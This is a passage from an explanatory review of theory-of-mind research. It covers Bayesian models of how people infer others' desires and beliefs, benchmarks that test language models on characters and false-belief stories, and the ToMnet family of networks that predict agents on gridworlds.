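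People who watched an animation of this judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also thought he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, which was not in the scene. Each part of his walk supports these judgments. He passed the Korean truck, so he hoped for something better. He turned back from the Lebanese truck, so Lebanese food wasn't what he was hoping for. The detour made sense only if he thought there was a fair chance that the Mexican truck was there.

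For a single action, the model's version of Bayes' rule is

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The first term is how likely the student is to act as he did, given what he now believes and wants. The second describes how he revises his beliefs based on what he sees, the third describes what he can see from where he stands, and the last is the prior. The model repeats the calculation as he walks.

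Baker and colleagues compared the model's answers with people's average judgments in two experiments. In the first, 16 people rated the desires and initial beliefs of agents in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw only an agent's path and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The researchers also tested two reduced versions of the model, one whose agents always know the true state of the world and one whose agents don't care how far they walk. Finally, they tested a set of simple rules based on the direction of movement.

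| Correlation with human judgments | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | .91 | .78 | .91 |
| Agents know everything | .72 | −.02 | .63 |
| Walking costs nothing | .75 | .10 | .46 |
| Movement rules | .62 | .77 | .61 |

The movement rules matched people's judgments of belief about as well as the full model did, but they did worse on everything else, and the researchers had to refit them for each experiment. Removing either beliefs or costs from the model also made it worse at inferring desires. This is good evidence that people consider someone's desires, beliefs and effort together.

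The fit is evidence about how people reason, not about whether they are right, because the researchers invented the agents. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have behaved as shown, so the fit covers only rational behaviour.

Each scenario in the first experiment had a new agent with a new name, so that participants would not carry over what they had learned about an earlier one. Every judgment therefore rested on one walk. The model started with roughly equal probabilities for all the tastes and beliefs it covered, so it contained no information about which foods are popular. But the researchers had built in the general assumptions that people see what is in front of them, update their beliefs sensibly and avoid needless effort. With these assumptions, a single walk was usually enough for the model to match the conclusions that people reach.

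That general picture is also a prior, and it can be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may extend it to situations where others don't plan well. If a coworker doesn't help with something that would have taken him a minute, we tend to conclude that he doesn't care. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that he may have wanted to help but planned badly, or that helping may have been harder for him than we assume.

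### How observers learn what to expect of people

In the five-action example, the experimenters chose a, but an observer of real people has to learn it. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how, starting from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Somebody empties several bags of marbles and finds that some bags are all black and others all white. He then draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that the rest of that bag is black too. One marble is enough only because he has learned that each bag holds a single colour. Kemp and colleagues call such knowledge an overhypothesis, meaning abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers.

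It also applies to cases the learner has never seen. If he draws a green marble from the next bag, he will expect the rest to be green too, even though he has never seen a bag of green marbles.

Their model has three levels. The bottom level contains the proportions of colours in each bag. The middle level contains the average proportions across all bags and a number, α, for how mixed the bags tend to be, which corresponds to 5a in the formula for the five actions. The top level is a prior on these quantities, which the researchers supply. The model infers the two lower levels together from the marbles alone.

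Kemp and colleagues applied the model to a task in which people imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. The researchers gave the model data on 20 members of each of 20 other tribes. Skin colour was the same throughout each tribe, while obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. After observing one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of the tribe had brown skin. It had to observe many more obese members before it predicted that most of the tribe was obese. A version with α fixed at 1 could not use the earlier tribes to learn about a new one, and it estimated 75% for both features.

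The same reasoning applies to people and their acts as to tribes and their members, so one observation may settle one question about a stranger and barely help with another. A short phone call is enough to learn somebody's accent, because accents rarely change from one day to the next, but we learn much less from it about whether that person is usually cheerful.

The model also suggests how an observer should divide a limited number of observations. Kemp and colleagues drew 64 marbles in total, split evenly across different numbers of single-coloured bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model made confident inferences about those two bags but not about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about how mixed a bag tends to be, because that requires at least two marbles from the same bag. It learned most about bags in general from two marbles from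 each of 32 bags. Two per bag is best for this particular task, and people are harder to read than marbles, but an observer who sees each person only once likewise cannot learn how much one person's behaviour tends to vary.

General knowledge can even come before knowledge of individuals. In another simulation, the model was given two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. It could then estimate with fair certainty how mixed a bag tends to be, but its estimates of each bag's contents remained uncertain. Similarly, a ticket inspector, who meets a great many people briefly, might know a lot about people in general and very little about any particular passenger.

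The best evidence in this work that children learn overhypotheses comes from an experiment on objects by Linda Smith and colleagues, which Kemp and colleagues modelled. Over eight weeks, 17-month-olds were taught names for four invented kinds of object, using two examples of each that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The children then saw an object of a new kind and chose which of three others was the same kind of thing. They picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% of the time in a repeat of the experiment, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They were about 19 months old by then, and children that age don't normally do this. Eight objects were apparently enough to teach them that shape matters for object kinds in general.

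When the experimenters ran the same training without names, the children no longer extended the lesson to new kinds, a result the model had not predicted. Kemp and colleagues suggest that, without names, the children may not have realised that each pair belonged together.

The model has to start with a top-level prior. Kemp and colleagues accept this and aim for a prior so simple that nobody would object to it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) counts both learning to learn and an early understanding of other people's goals and beliefs among the reasons humans need so little data. Its argument does not depend on whether infants are born with that understanding or acquire it.

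Jara-Ettinger and colleagues ask a similar question about tastes. Children might learn what most people like by comparing many individuals, or they might first assume that everybody likes the same things and discover the differences later. The 14-month-olds who offered crackers to a woman who had just shown she preferred broccoli seem to fit the second possibility. But they may have offered her crackers because most of the people they knew would have wanted them.

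## What do the usual tests of machines measure?

An observer with good prior expectations about people can learn a lot about a stranger from a few observations. A test of this ability should therefore give higher scores to machines with better prior expectations. Two established kinds of test don't do this. One provides so much text about each character that the machine's prior expectations hardly matter. The other, the false-belief story, puts a character in a situation where almost anybody would do the same thing.

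### Guessing who is speaking

In *TVSHOWGUESS*, Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) took the scripts of five television series (*Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory*, *The Office*, *Frasier* and *Gilmore Girls*) and replaced the main characters' names in each scene with random labels such as P0 and P1. The machine sees the scene and a list of its main characters, at most six, and has to match each label to a character. It may also use every earlier scene of the series. This text averages 137,568 tokens (words or parts of words) per character, about the length of a novel, and reaches as many as 516,191.

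Sang and colleagues built their two best models on the language models BERT and Longformer. Each named about 75% of the speakers correctly, compared with 37% for random guessing. A person who had not watched the seasons in question got 98.7% right for *Friends* and 89.8% for *The Big Bang Theory*, though only on a sample of the scenes. The best model scores for those two series were 77% and 64%. A second person, who had seen every episode, checked the first person's mistakes and judged that most of those cases could not be solved from the scripts alone.

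These models date from 2022, so the gap between their performance and people's is out of date, but how they stored information about characters still shows what the test rewards. Their input was only the current scene, so any information about a character's past had to be stored in their weights during training, and each character had a separate set of weights. Such a model can learn to recognise Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory*, but it has no weights for a character who joins the show next season.

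Sang and colleagues also studied what a person needs to know to solve the task. Two researchers went through 105 scenes from two of the series and recorded the evidence that identified each speaker. Some speakers required more than one kind of evidence, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Evidence | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Way of speaking | 0.7% | 9.9% |
| Personality | 7.3% | 21.9% |
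| Facts about the character | 20.5% | 33.1% |
| The character's memories | 36.4% | 27.2% |
| Background given in the scene | 33.1% | 12.6% |
| Somebody says the character's name | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Ruling out the other candidates | 8.6% | 22.5% |

Personality mattered for identifying only 7% of the speakers in *Friends*, while memory mattered for 36%. In one scene from *The Big Bang Theory*, memory is enough to identify the speaker. Either Leonard or Penny asks whether the other minds if the speaker and "the guys" invest in Stuart's comic-book store. Leonard and his friends had discussed this in an earlier scene, so a viewer who remembers it can tell that the speaker is Leonard without knowing anything about his personality.

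Viewers needed the characters' history for 46% of the speakers in *Friends* and 68% in *The Big Bang Theory*. The average is 57%, slightly below the figure of more than 60% in Sang and colleagues' introduction. Most of the models did about 20% worse on these cases than on the rest. Finding the right piece of history was also difficult. When Sang and colleagues gave a search program 20 earlier scenes to choose from, its top three results contained only 35.5% of the scenes that people had relied on, compared with the 15% expected from picking three at random.

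More text about a character did not guarantee better recognition either. One model identified Sheldon correctly 87% of the time after training on about 8,100 of his lines, and Amy only 42% of the time after about 1,700 of hers. It did worst on Howard, at 36%, even though he had about 4,000 lines. The six main characters of *Friends* all had between 6,000 and 7,600 lines, but their scores ranged from 64% for Monica to 88% for Rachel.

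An older test, by Lucie Flekova and Iryna Gurevych (2015), concentrates on traits. As Sang and colleagues describe it, machines read whole novels, about 22,000 sentences long, and classified the characters' personalities from what the characters say and do. This separates personality from memory of particular events, but the machine only has to label each character, not predict behavior, such as what an introvert would do at a particular party.

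With so much evidence about each character, a prior has almost no effect. For the agents with five possible actions, observers with different priors disagreed widely after one move. If they instead see an agent go left in 6,000 of 10,000 moves, the formula for those agents has an observer who expected consistent agents give left a probability of 60.00%, and one who expected varied agents give it 59.94%. One of them may have started with a badly wrong picture of agents in general, but their predictions are now too similar to show which.

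Experience of other people can still help a machine follow a conversation. Sang and colleagues added scenes from the other series to the training data, and accuracy had levelled off by the time all five were included. But five series with six main characters each give a model at most 30 people to learn from. This may be one reason why, in tests by Yu and colleagues, a model trained on those series named 46% of film characters correctly, while one trained on films named 53%.

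### Does it help to know the whole story?

In *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a long record helps people. Their test, CharToM-QA, has 1,035 questions about what characters in 20 classic novels believe, intend, feel or want. One question in six is about *Madame Bovary*. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help turn readers' notes from reading apps into questions, and people with a background in literature checked the results.

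Eight people who had doctorates or were working towards them answered 150 of the questions, each with four possible answers. Half of each participant's questions were about novels they had read and half about novels they had not. They answered after reading a short passage, and could revise their answer after reading a longer one. Zhou and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4o and to two models that reason step by step before answering, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They also looked separately at the 104 indirect questions, whose answers do not appear in the passage even in other words.

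| Correct answers | All, short passage | All, longer passage | Indirect, short passage | Indirect, longer passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who had read the novel | 59.3% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 60.6% |
| People who had not | 41.3% | 48.7% | 33.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% | 46.2% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% | 50.4% | 40.2% |

People scored 18 percentage points higher on novels they knew when given the short passage, and 13 points higher when given the longer one. Zhou and colleagues report a gap of about 21 points, which matches only the indirect questions. The same eight people gave both sets of answers, so the gap can't arise because readers of these novels are better at such questions in general. With 150 questions, the margin of error on the 18-point gap is about 11 points either way. Knowing the novel almost certainly helps,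 but we can't tell from this study whether it helps a little or a lot.

We also can't tell which part of that knowledge helps. Somebody who has read *Anna Karenina* knows both what Anna is like and what she does next, and the test lets people reason backwards from later events. A comparison with people who had read only as far as the passage would help separate the effects of these two kinds of knowledge.

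All three models did worse on these 150 questions when they saw the longer passage. On the full set of questions, where Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and five weaker models, passage length made little difference. The models may be bad at connecting distant paragraphs, or they may have already learned about these novels in training, from the text and from reviews, in which case a few more pages would add little. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits the second explanation, since it began by recalling the character's background or earlier events in 76 of the 100 answers that Zhou and colleagues examined. If that explanation is right, a machine tested on famous novels has a much longer record of each character than the passage provides.

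*EvolvTrip* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 models on LitCharToM, its test of 2,539 questions about characters in classic novels, with and without summaries of the earlier plot. Its tables show that the summaries helped some models and hurt others, although its text says they made the task harder for all of them. The seven models with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer lost between 3 and 7 percentage points, while the other nine gained between 0.1 and almost 8. A model's score with a long record therefore depends partly on how well it handles long texts, which is a different skill from understanding people.

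For some purposes, a test needs a long record. A machine that works with the same person for years has to find the earlier event that explains today's remark, as with the comic-book store. It also has to notice when the person changes. Suppose a man took sugar in his coffee every day for ten years and gave it up a month ago. An observer who counts every cup equally will think there is a 99% chance that he takes sugar tomorrow, although he will probably refuse it. A test with only five observations of each person could not expose this mistake.

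Yang and colleagues keep track of such changes with short notes on what each character believes, wants, feels and intends, each marked with the part of the story it comes from. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 71% to 74% when it had these notes as well as the plot summaries. The improvement is hard to interpret because GPT-4o wrote both the notes and the questions, in both cases with access to the characters' private thoughts. Some notes may therefore come close to giving away the answer.

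### Stories in which anyone would do the same

In a standard false-belief story, an observer can predict that Sally will look for her ball in the basket without knowing what she is like. If every trait she might have leads to the same act, the prediction doesn't depend on how common the observer thinks each trait is. A machine can therefore get full marks on the story even if its picture of how people differ is badly wrong.

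Much of the debate about these stories is about whether language models solve them by reasoning about beliefs or by recognising a familiar plot. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the debate began. Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new stories, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would now see the popcorn.

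The unaltered stories have since become easy for strong models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini several Sally–Anne stories, including some about what one character thinks another believes. Grok 3 Mini made the only mistake. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to say how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the one where the character believed the object was and nothing to the one that held it. The older GPT-4o was much less reliable and sometimes chose the container that now stood where the right one had been.

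Weaker models still struggle with false-belief stories. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), only 14 of 41 open-weight models responded reliably to what the character knew, and the best accuracy was 74.5%, about the same as GPT-3 had achieved in earlier work. These stories can therefore still separate weak models from strong ones, but we can learn little more about the strong ones from them. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) notes that on several older tests built from templates, models score close to full marks when prompted to reason step by step.

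Results on altered stories are more mixed. De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of Ullman's changes because newer models might have seen the originals in training. In one, a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" contains toys. Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 all recognised that a man who finds the box will know it contains toys. In another, a man named Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake would believe his own label, but it corrected itself when asked why. It did not make the mistake with reasoning switched on.

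Nearly every model failed two of the altered stories. In the first, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to an aquarium. Adu comes back and enters the room. The intended answer is that he will look in the aquarium, because he can see the flower there. GPT-5 got half marks and the others got nothing. In the second, the flower is moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, and every model failed. Claude called this a classic false-belief task in its reasoning, which suggests that it recognised the plot and overlooked the change.

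De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they cannot picture the room. But the wording of the stories may also explain the failures. Both stories add that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and then ask where he will "look for" the flower, as if he had not yet seen it. Some people might well answer "the chest" too, and de Haan and colleagues report no human scores, so these failures are weak evidence of a missing ability.

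Scores that de Haan and colleagues take from earlier research on a reworded set of stories give better evidence of plot recognition. OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly, but only 36% of the questions about characters whose beliefs were true. A model that too readily names the place where the character last saw the object before leaving will do very well on false beliefs and badly on true ones. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. These models are old now, but o1-preview would have got a perfect score on a test that included only false beliefs.

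A model that answers correctly may still be doing more than recognizing the plot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small language models as the models processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could recover what the character believed separately from what was true. So even small models can distinguish the two, although that does not guarantee that they use the distinction when they answer, let alone when they act. According to *EnactToM* (2026), some models in earlier tests tracked beliefs correctly but failed to act on them.

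A machine could hardly understand people if it got wrong what they had seen, but this part of understanding depends least on who the person is. De Haan and colleagues included a few stories in which character can matter more. In one, a boy cleaning the kitchen knocks over a packet of flour, spilling it everywhere, and his father comes in and remarks on how clean the kitchen is. The intended answer is that the father is being sarcastic. Claude and Grok 3 Mini considered this but answered that he had not yet noticed the mess. Sarcasm is the more likely explanation for most fathers, but perhaps not for one who is short-sighted and always kind. The story includes no earlier scenes of the father, so a machine can only rely on what fathers are generally like.

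### Did every earlier test use a long record?

Yu and colleagues, who built the test with film characters, justify it partly by claiming that "all existing assessments" use a lot of data about each character. This is a fair description of the tests of character understanding they had in mind, such as TVShowGuess and Flekova and Gurevych's personality test, but it is wrong about theory-of-mind tests in general. Zhou and colleagues compare CharToM-QA with 11 other tests, most of them built on short stories or conversations, and nine of the 11 give no background about the characters.

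The remaining two, OpenToM and NegotiationToM, specify characters' preferences in advance, and OpenToM also specifies their personality traits. The answer therefore depends on the individual, as it does for Conway and colleagues' suspicious Sally. But a machine that is told Sally is suspicious does not have to infer this from what she does. Games against a single opponent do require the machine to learn about the opponent from their actions. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 adapted its play to opponents of differing sophistication.

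Yu and colleagues' claim that earlier tests give too much data about each character conflicts with their own survey of earlier work. In the survey, they complain that tests in artificial settings use roles with no clear link to any specific character, which is almost the opposite problem. They can justify a new test without this claim, because a test can fail to measure few-shot learning about people either by giving too much evidence about each person or by having answers that do not depend on the person.

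The claim also leaves out tests outside language. In machine versions of the infant experiments, a model is given only a few of an agent's choices before it has to predict what the agent will do next. In 2018, six years before the film test appeared, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a network on predicting the behavior of unfamiliar agents from ten or fewer past episodes.

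## Can a network learn to model agents it has never met?

Rabinowitz and colleagues were the first to treat machine theory of mind as a meta-learning problem, using a network they called ToMnet. An inverse-planning model can infer a lot from a single walk because researchers build in the assumptions that people see what is in front of them and avoid needless effort. ToMnet starts without these assumptions and has to learn, from examples alone, how agents generally behave and how to work out what is distinctive about one of them. The agents are simple programs moving around a grid, so the results are about predicting programs rather than people. But because the researchers built the agents, they could control exactly which ones the network had observed before, which nobody can do with a human observer.

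### How ToMnet works

Each grid is 11 squares by 11 and contains randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. The agents have the same five possible actions as in the earlier calculation. In most of the experiments, an episode ends when the agent "consumes" one of the objects by stepping onto it. Training repeats these steps, in most experiments about 32 million times:

1. Pick an agent from the training population, without telling the network which one it is.
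2. Show the network some of the agent's past episodes, each in a different grid.
3. Put the same agent in a new grid, and perhaps let it make a few moves.
4. Have the network predict what the agent will do next.
5. Compare the prediction with what the agent does, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the error.

The network has three parts. The character net reads the past episodes. It turns each one into a short list of numbers, usually two or eight, and adds the lists together to get the agent's character embedding:

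character embedding = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode N)

The mental-state net takes the current episode so far and the character embedding, and produces a second embedding. The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state of the grid, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, the objects it will consume, and the squares where it will spend its time.

This division resembles the one between traits and mental states. A preference for blue objects lasts from one grid to the next, so it belongs in the character embedding, while having just passed a blue object belongs in the mental-state embedding. But the researchers don't label anything as a trait. They train all three parts together, and the embeddings come to represent whatever makes the predictions more accurate.

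Adding up the episodes works much like adding up sightings in the formula for the five actions. If there are no past episodes, the total is zero and the network can only predict what is usual for the kind of agents it trained on. But a sum is the same in any order, so the character net can't distinguish an agent that has just given up a habit, like the man who stopped taking sugar in his coffee, from one that has just acquired it.

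The network's general theory of mind is in its weights (φ in the meta-learning scheme), which stay fixed after training. Its agent-specific theory of mind is the embedding (θᵢ), which it computes anew for each agent. To model a new agent, the network only has to run the character net on that agent's past episodes, with no further training. An inverse-planning model compares many possible goals and beliefs each time it observes an agent, whereas ToMnet does most of its computation during training.

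### Random agents

The first experiment used the agents with five fixed action probabilities. ToMnet's predictions came close to the correct Bayesian ones, although the researchers hadn't given it the formula. When they limited the embedding to two numbers, agents lay in different directions from the centre depending on which action they had taken most. The embedding stored roughly how often each agent took each action, which is the information the formula needs.

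Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested each network on populations it had not trained on. Its predictions worsened by about as much as the exact calculation gives for an observer with the wrong prior. So the network had learned its training population well, and more training on the same agents would not have improved its predictions about the new ones.

The researchers say this experiment should not be surprising, since earlier work had shown that neural networks can learn to approximate Bayesian inference. It is useful as a check because we know the best possible prediction, and the network nearly reaches it. The later experiments have no exact answer to compare with.

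### Agents with goals

The next agents had preferences and planned their routes perfectly. Each got a large reward for consuming one of the four objects, very little for the others, and a small penalty for every step. After watching one complete episode, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would go for in a new grid and roughly what route it would take. The evidence is mostly worked examples, which show that the network can make these predictions but give less indication of how often it gets them right.

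In a harder version, the network saw only one move from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with more moves, but they were better than chance even with none. For example, it predicted that an agent in a corner would leave it, and that an agent would consume the only object it could reach. One grid had a closed chamber with a blue object inside. ToMnet predicted that an agent starting in the chamber would consume the blue object even if its earlier moves suggested that it preferred pink, because wandering until time ran out would bring a larger penalty. The situation can outweigh an agent's traits, as it does for the person chased by a bear.

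The researchers then made walking very expensive for a fifth of the agents, which therefore usually went to whatever was closest. From one episode, ToMnet could often tell which kind of agent it was watching:

- If the agent had gone a long way to reach an orange object, the network predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in the new grid.
- If the agent had taken a green object that happened to be closest, the network mostly predicted that it would take whatever was closest next time.

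This is the reasoning from the café example, where a long walk shows a preference that a short one would not. The observer in that example started with a theory of costs and rewards, whereas ToMnet learned to make the same distinction by watching agents for whom costs and rewards mattered. ToMnet still depended on the agents behaving rationally, but it learned that pattern from examples instead of having it built into its design.

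### Three types of trained agent

To get a less predictable population, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that were themselves neural networks, trained by trial and error. These agents earned the most by reaching a star and then consuming their favourite object. There were three types. Blind agents could not see the grid and relied on remembering their own moves and rewards. The second type saw the 5 × 5 squares around it but had no memory, and the third had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then had to predict the behaviour of 120 others after seeing four past episodes of each.

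The network was not given the agents' types, but its predictions suited each type. It predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall and then turn, that agents without memory would consume objects they came across, and that agents with both sight and memory would explore and look for the star.

To find out what each part of ToMnet contributed, the researchers trained versions with parts missing. The table gives their errors on the 120 new agents, where lower is better. The next-action error is the logarithmic score used earlier, and giving each of the five actions a 20% chance would score 1.61.

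| Version of the network | Next action | Objects consumed | Later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character embedding only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental-state embedding only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, but with another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

Using both embeddings raised the probability that the network typically assigned to the agent's actual action from about 33% to 48%. The character embedding accounted for nearly all the improvement in predicting which objects an agent would consume, which makes sense because a favourite object is a lasting trait. The last row shows that the full network relied heavily on this embedding. When the researchers swapped the character embeddings of different agents, its predictions of the next action became slightly worse than uniform guessing. Like the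 overconfident observer who meets an unfamiliar population, the network predicted worse with wrong information about an individual than with none.

The researchers could not interpret these agents' embeddings until they added a penalty that discouraged the character net from passing on more information than the predictions needed. Two of the numbers in each embedding then separated the three types, and two others separated the favourite objects. The embeddings of agents with sight but no memory also fell into two groups, which the researchers had not designed or known about. When they compared the network's predictions for the two groups, they found that one followed walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

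### A Sally–Anne test on a grid

An agent that sees only part of the grid can be wrong about the rest. To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes swapped the positions of the four objects when an agent reached the star. If the agent couldn't see the swap, its next move was the same as if nothing had changed. ToMnet, which was always given the whole grid, had to predict that move.

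In the main test, an agent that preferred blue saw a blue object and then had to walk away from it to reach the star. Without a swap, it should then turn back. Agents were much less likely to turn back when a swap happened close by, because they could see that the blue object had gone, but a swap out of sight made no difference. ToMnet predicted the same pattern for agents it had not trained on. It also got the general pattern right in randomly generated grids, although it tended to predict that agents would react a little to changes they couldn't see. It also predicted that they would eventually discover the change and correct their course.

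In a further version, the agents' fields of view ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 squares, and the network had to infer from past behaviour how far each one could see. This avoids a weakness of the standard false-belief story, where the right answer is the same for nearly everybody. Only an agent with a wide view will notice when an object moves three squares away, so the observer has to know something about the individual. ToMnet's predictions differed between the agents in the right direction.

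Swaps occurred in one in ten of the training episodes in which an agent reached the star, so the network might have memorised what agents do after a swap. The researchers checked this by training it on episodes without swaps, and the results were qualitatively the same. They call this their most surprising finding, but they give the network's design no special credit because it is simple. They conclude that an observer can learn that others act on their own picture of the world just by watching competent agents who see only part of it.

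It is plausible that the network learned to take account of what each agent had seen, because even without swaps, the agents ignored objects they had never seen and went back to ones they had. A simpler explanation is that it learned the distance beyond which changes don't affect each agent's next move. This could have been enough to predict well, because the agents' view was a square of fixed size that walls did not block, so what an agent could see depended only on distance. The network's predictions faded gradually with distance rather than stopping at the edge of the agent's view, which fits the simpler explanation at least as well. A test with a screen between the agent and a nearby object would help separate the two explanations, because the object would be close but out of sight.

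In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) make this objection more generally. They argue that shortcuts can explain many findings about theory of mind in deep learning systems, because the tasks are too narrow to rule shortcuts out. Tests of language models have the same problem. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* found that some of these tests could be solved with up to 99% accuracy by using accidental regularities.

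Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin criticise ToMnet more directly in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They built an open version, ToMnet-N, which left out the mental-state net and used more varied maps. It also predicted agents' routes accurately, including in a false-belief test. They attribute this mostly to pattern recognition rather than "genuine" inference, and point out that about a tenth of the training data involved false beliefs. The original experiment without swaps addresses the second point fairly well, at least for the original network. Their short paper reports neither scores nor a similar check.

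The contrast between recognising patterns and inferring mental states is also less clear than it sounds. In the experiment with random agents, the network learned patterns in the data, and the result was close to correct inference. A more useful question is in which unfamiliar situations the network's predictions would still be right.

### How new were the new agents?

The 120 test agents were new in a limited sense. They had the same designs, tasks and favourite objects as the training agents, and differed from them because their training had started from different random numbers. The researchers trained 30 networks for the test, ten of each type, and made four versions of each by switching the object colours in its input. They had also kept only the 20 most successful of every 33 networks, so neither the training group nor the test group contained really incompetent agents. ToMnet's error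 in predicting the next action was 0.73 on the new agents and 0.72 on the old ones, which is good evidence that it had not just memorised individuals. This doesn't show how ToMnet would do with a type of agent it had never seen. The experiment with random agents tested that, and the predictions got worse.

Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. All the worlds were simple grids with one agent. The observer saw everything, whereas people often have to work out what somebody else knows that they don't. In the last experiment, ToMnet also learned to report where an agent believed each object was, but only because the researchers had trained the agents to state their beliefs and used these statements as the correct answers. People seldom get such direct access to what others believe. The researchers suggest that an observer might learn from its own mental states instead, or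 from what others tell it, but they tested neither idea. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) add that the network learned representations of "mental states" only for artificial agents.

Another objection is that ToMnet needs too much training. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that, as Julian Jara-Ettinger pointed out, ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The labels are less of a problem than they sound, because in the experiments on goals they were only what the agent did next, which anyone who keeps watching can see. But no infant sees 175,000 demonstrations a day. ToMnet needs few observations of each new agent only because it has already trained on an enormous number of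 observations of other agents.

### Later versions

Most of ToMnet's successors still learn from many agents but change how the network uses the past episodes. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), an agent's past behaviour sets some of the prediction net's weights instead of being one more input. The idea is that a trait changes how an agent responds to a situation. A cautious person and a reckless one can both see a gap in the traffic, but only the reckless one will run across.

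The researchers compared this system, Trait-ToM, with ToMnet on agents that had to find a key and a door of their favourite colour. Some of the agents searched at random, while others guessed where an object was and went to check. At each step, the networks had to infer whether the agent was trying to find something, go to it or pick it up. The table shows how often each network was right about the agents that guessed and checked, in grids where no obstacles were hidden from the network.

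| Order of training | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of agent mixed together | 75.9% | 82.1% |
| One kind at a time, guessers first | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| One kind at a time, random searchers first | 46.6% | 54.6% |

Trait-ToM did better than the other network each time, but the order of training affected accuracy far more than the network's design did. Both networks were much more accurate after training on different kinds of agent mixed together than after training on one kind at a time, though people rarely meet others in such a mixture.

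The same group's *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) addresses forgetting. ToMnet compresses everything it has seen of an agent into one short list of numbers, which may lose a detail that becomes important later. The new system, ToMMY, stores individual moments from past episodes and looks up those most relevant to the present. Its observer also sees only the room the agent is in, which is more realistic.

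In its hardest test, the agent sees some keys in one room, walks through a second, and finds a box in a third whose colour indicates which key to fetch. While the agent is away, the keys change places. When it returns, the observer can see where the keys are now, but must remember where they were at the start and what colour the box was to predict where the agent will go. ToMMY's predictions were closer to the truth than ToMnet's. However, like the question about the comic-book store, this test mainly measures whether the observer can find the right earlier event, here within the current episode. The past episodes contain nothing about which key the agent wants, so they can help only with more general features, such as how far the agent can see.

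ToMnet and these two successors mostly observe agents without interacting with them. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) puts a ToMnet inside a member of a team. Two agents cook and serve onion soup in a simulated kitchen. Each has one of seven profiles, such as a cook, a server or a follower that just stays close to its partner. The agent with the ToMnet sees only part of what is going on. It uses the ToMnet's embeddings of its partner to plan its actions, and replans when events differ too much from its plan.

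Its character net averages the past episodes instead of adding them. This keeps the embedding on the same scale however many episodes there are, but it can hide how much evidence there is, because the average of five identical episodes is the same as one of them. For the varied agents with five possible actions, that would erase the difference between a 25% prediction after one episode and a 40% prediction after five identical ones.

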